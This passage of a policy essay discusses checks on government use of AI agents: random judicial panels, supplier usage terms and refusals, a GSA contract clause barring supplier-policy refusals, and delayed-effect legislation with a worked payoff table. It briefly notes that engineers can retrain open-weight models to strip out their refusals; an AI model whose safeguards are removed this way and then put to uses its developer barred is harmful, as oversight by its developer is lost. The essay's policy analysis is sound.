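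Requiring AI agents to obey judges could also give one judge too much power. If a single ruling changed the behaviour of every government agent overnight, people on both sides would look for a judge who agreed with them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such cases to three district judges chosen at random nationwide. Suppose one judge in ten holds an unusual view of the law. A plaintiff who can choose the judge will find one almost every time. A single random judge would hold that view 10% of the time, and a majority of three random judges would hold it about 3% of the time.

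### What a supplier can refuse

The companies that make AI models can restrain a government without waiting for Congress. They set terms for how customers may use a model, and they can train it to refuse some requests. If the model runs on their own computers, they can also cut off a customer who breaks the terms. If the commission's supplier didn't allow customers to impose fines without human review, an official who wanted to fine importers automatically would have to hide this or find another supplier.

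Anthropic tried to set such limits on the Pentagon's use of its Claude models, refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Anthropic sued, but even a complete victory probably wouldn't force the Pentagon to keep buying from a company it distrusted. Anthropic also couldn't prevent a competitor from accepting the Pentagon's terms.

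The following month the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the draft after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting commercial terms. It also barred the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies.

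The word "lawful" limits the government less than it appears to, because the government's lawyers would usually be the first to decide what it meant. Under this clause, a supplier that disagreed with them would have had little right to refuse. Someone would have had to challenge the use in court and win, possibly after the government had used the model for months.

The agency dropped both provisions in June. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* says that the new draft licensed the AI only for the purposes in each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) adds that suppliers would get written notice and a chance to fix a breach before losing a contract, and wouldn't have to reveal trade secrets in their documentation. The new draft left suppliers freer to refuse, but the trade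 secrets exemption could make it harder for agencies to find out how a model works.

Suppliers had complained about the March draft, partly because it threatened their intellectual property. Their objections may have restored a limit on government power, but companies can't be counted on to defend limits that reduce their sales. The government also writes its own purchasing terms, so a later administration could bring back the March version.

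A government can avoid suppliers' limits by using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer can't see what the model does on the government's computers or switch it off. Engineers can also retrain the model to remove many of its refusals. It may be less capable than the best commercial models, but a president could still use it to score asylum applications harshly.

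Some people also object to suppliers' limits because nobody elected the suppliers. If three companies made every good model and all of them refused to help with deportations, a president who had promised deportations and won could reasonably complain that a few executives had overruled the voters. The executives might also forbid a use under a president they dislike and allow it under the next. Schneier and Sanders's worry about "tech oligarchs" applies here even if the executives mean well.

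A company can answer that declining a job is different from governing, since the president can still hire people, buy from someone else or ask Congress for money to build a model. This argument is convincing while he has real alternatives, but it gets weaker as agencies lose the staff who could do the work without AI, because a supplier's refusal might then stop a programme altogether. Legislators could meet part of the objection by writing the most important limits into law, so that a firm that refused to help with mass surveillance would be enforcing a public decision rather than its own.

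### Why the party in power rarely wants new limits

O'Keefe's proposal that Congress approve the most sensitive government uses of AI in advance does well on the test, because a president who wanted to escape the limit would have to win a vote. Congress could achieve a similar effect by using spending bills to deny funding for AI agents that haven't passed an independent evaluation of whether they follow the law. An agency that spent money on them anyway would be breaking a much clearer rule than the ban on arbitrary action.

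Such a law would be hard to pass, because a party that holds the presidency would give up power now in return for protection it may not need for years. H.R. 67, a bill Skerry describes, would do the opposite. It would encourage agencies to use AI to review old regulations and analyse mass comments, and let agency heads order a review of any regulation they chose.

A rule that took effect only after the next presidential election might be easier to pass. In an invented example, a party values a term of unrestricted AI at +10 under its own president and −15 under the other party's. A law that restricts AI makes a term worth 0 to both parties. The table adds the party's values for the current term, when it holds the presidency, and the next term.

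| Party's chance of keeping the presidency | No law | Law that starts now | Law that starts after the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 0 | 10 |
| 70% | 12.5 | 0 | 10 |

The party would accept a law that took effect now only if its chance of winning the next election was below 20%. It would accept the delayed law at any chance below 60%, because it would keep its own power for the rest of the term, and it fears its opponents having that power more than it values another term with it. The delayed law would be harder to pass if the party feared its opponents less, or after a long period of one-party success. A government that had already used AI to improve its chances at the next election might be confident enough to refuse the law, which is a good reason to pass it early.

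The US Constitution contains two rules of this kind. The Twenty-second Amendment, which limits presidents to two elections, exempted Harry Truman, who was president when Congress proposed it. This exemption probably made the amendment easier to accept. The Twenty-seventh Amendment delays any change in congressional pay until after the next House election, so members who vote themselves a pay rise can't collect it until voters have had a chance to remove them.

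The Democrats who won Congress in the 2026 midterms could try this with AI. A law that took effect in January 2029 would not reduce President Trump's power, since he can't be elected again, but it might restrict a Republican successor. He would have to sign it unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. Many Democrats might not see the point of a bill that left him unrestricted for two more years. They could ask for a spending limit that applied to him now and accept the delayed law if they couldn't get that limit.

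The delayed law would be much easier to undo than a constitutional amendment, and a later Congress could repeal it, perhaps before it applied to anyone. But the new president couldn't repeal it alone, and because government is now usually divided, at least one opponent of repeal could probably block it.

The delay also gives the executive time to become dependent on AI. If an agency replaced its benefits staff with a model in 2027, a president who took office in 2029 could tell Congress that enforcing the law would stop people's payments. Congress could prevent this by requiring agencies, from the day the law passed, to keep enough trained staff to run each essential programme by hand.
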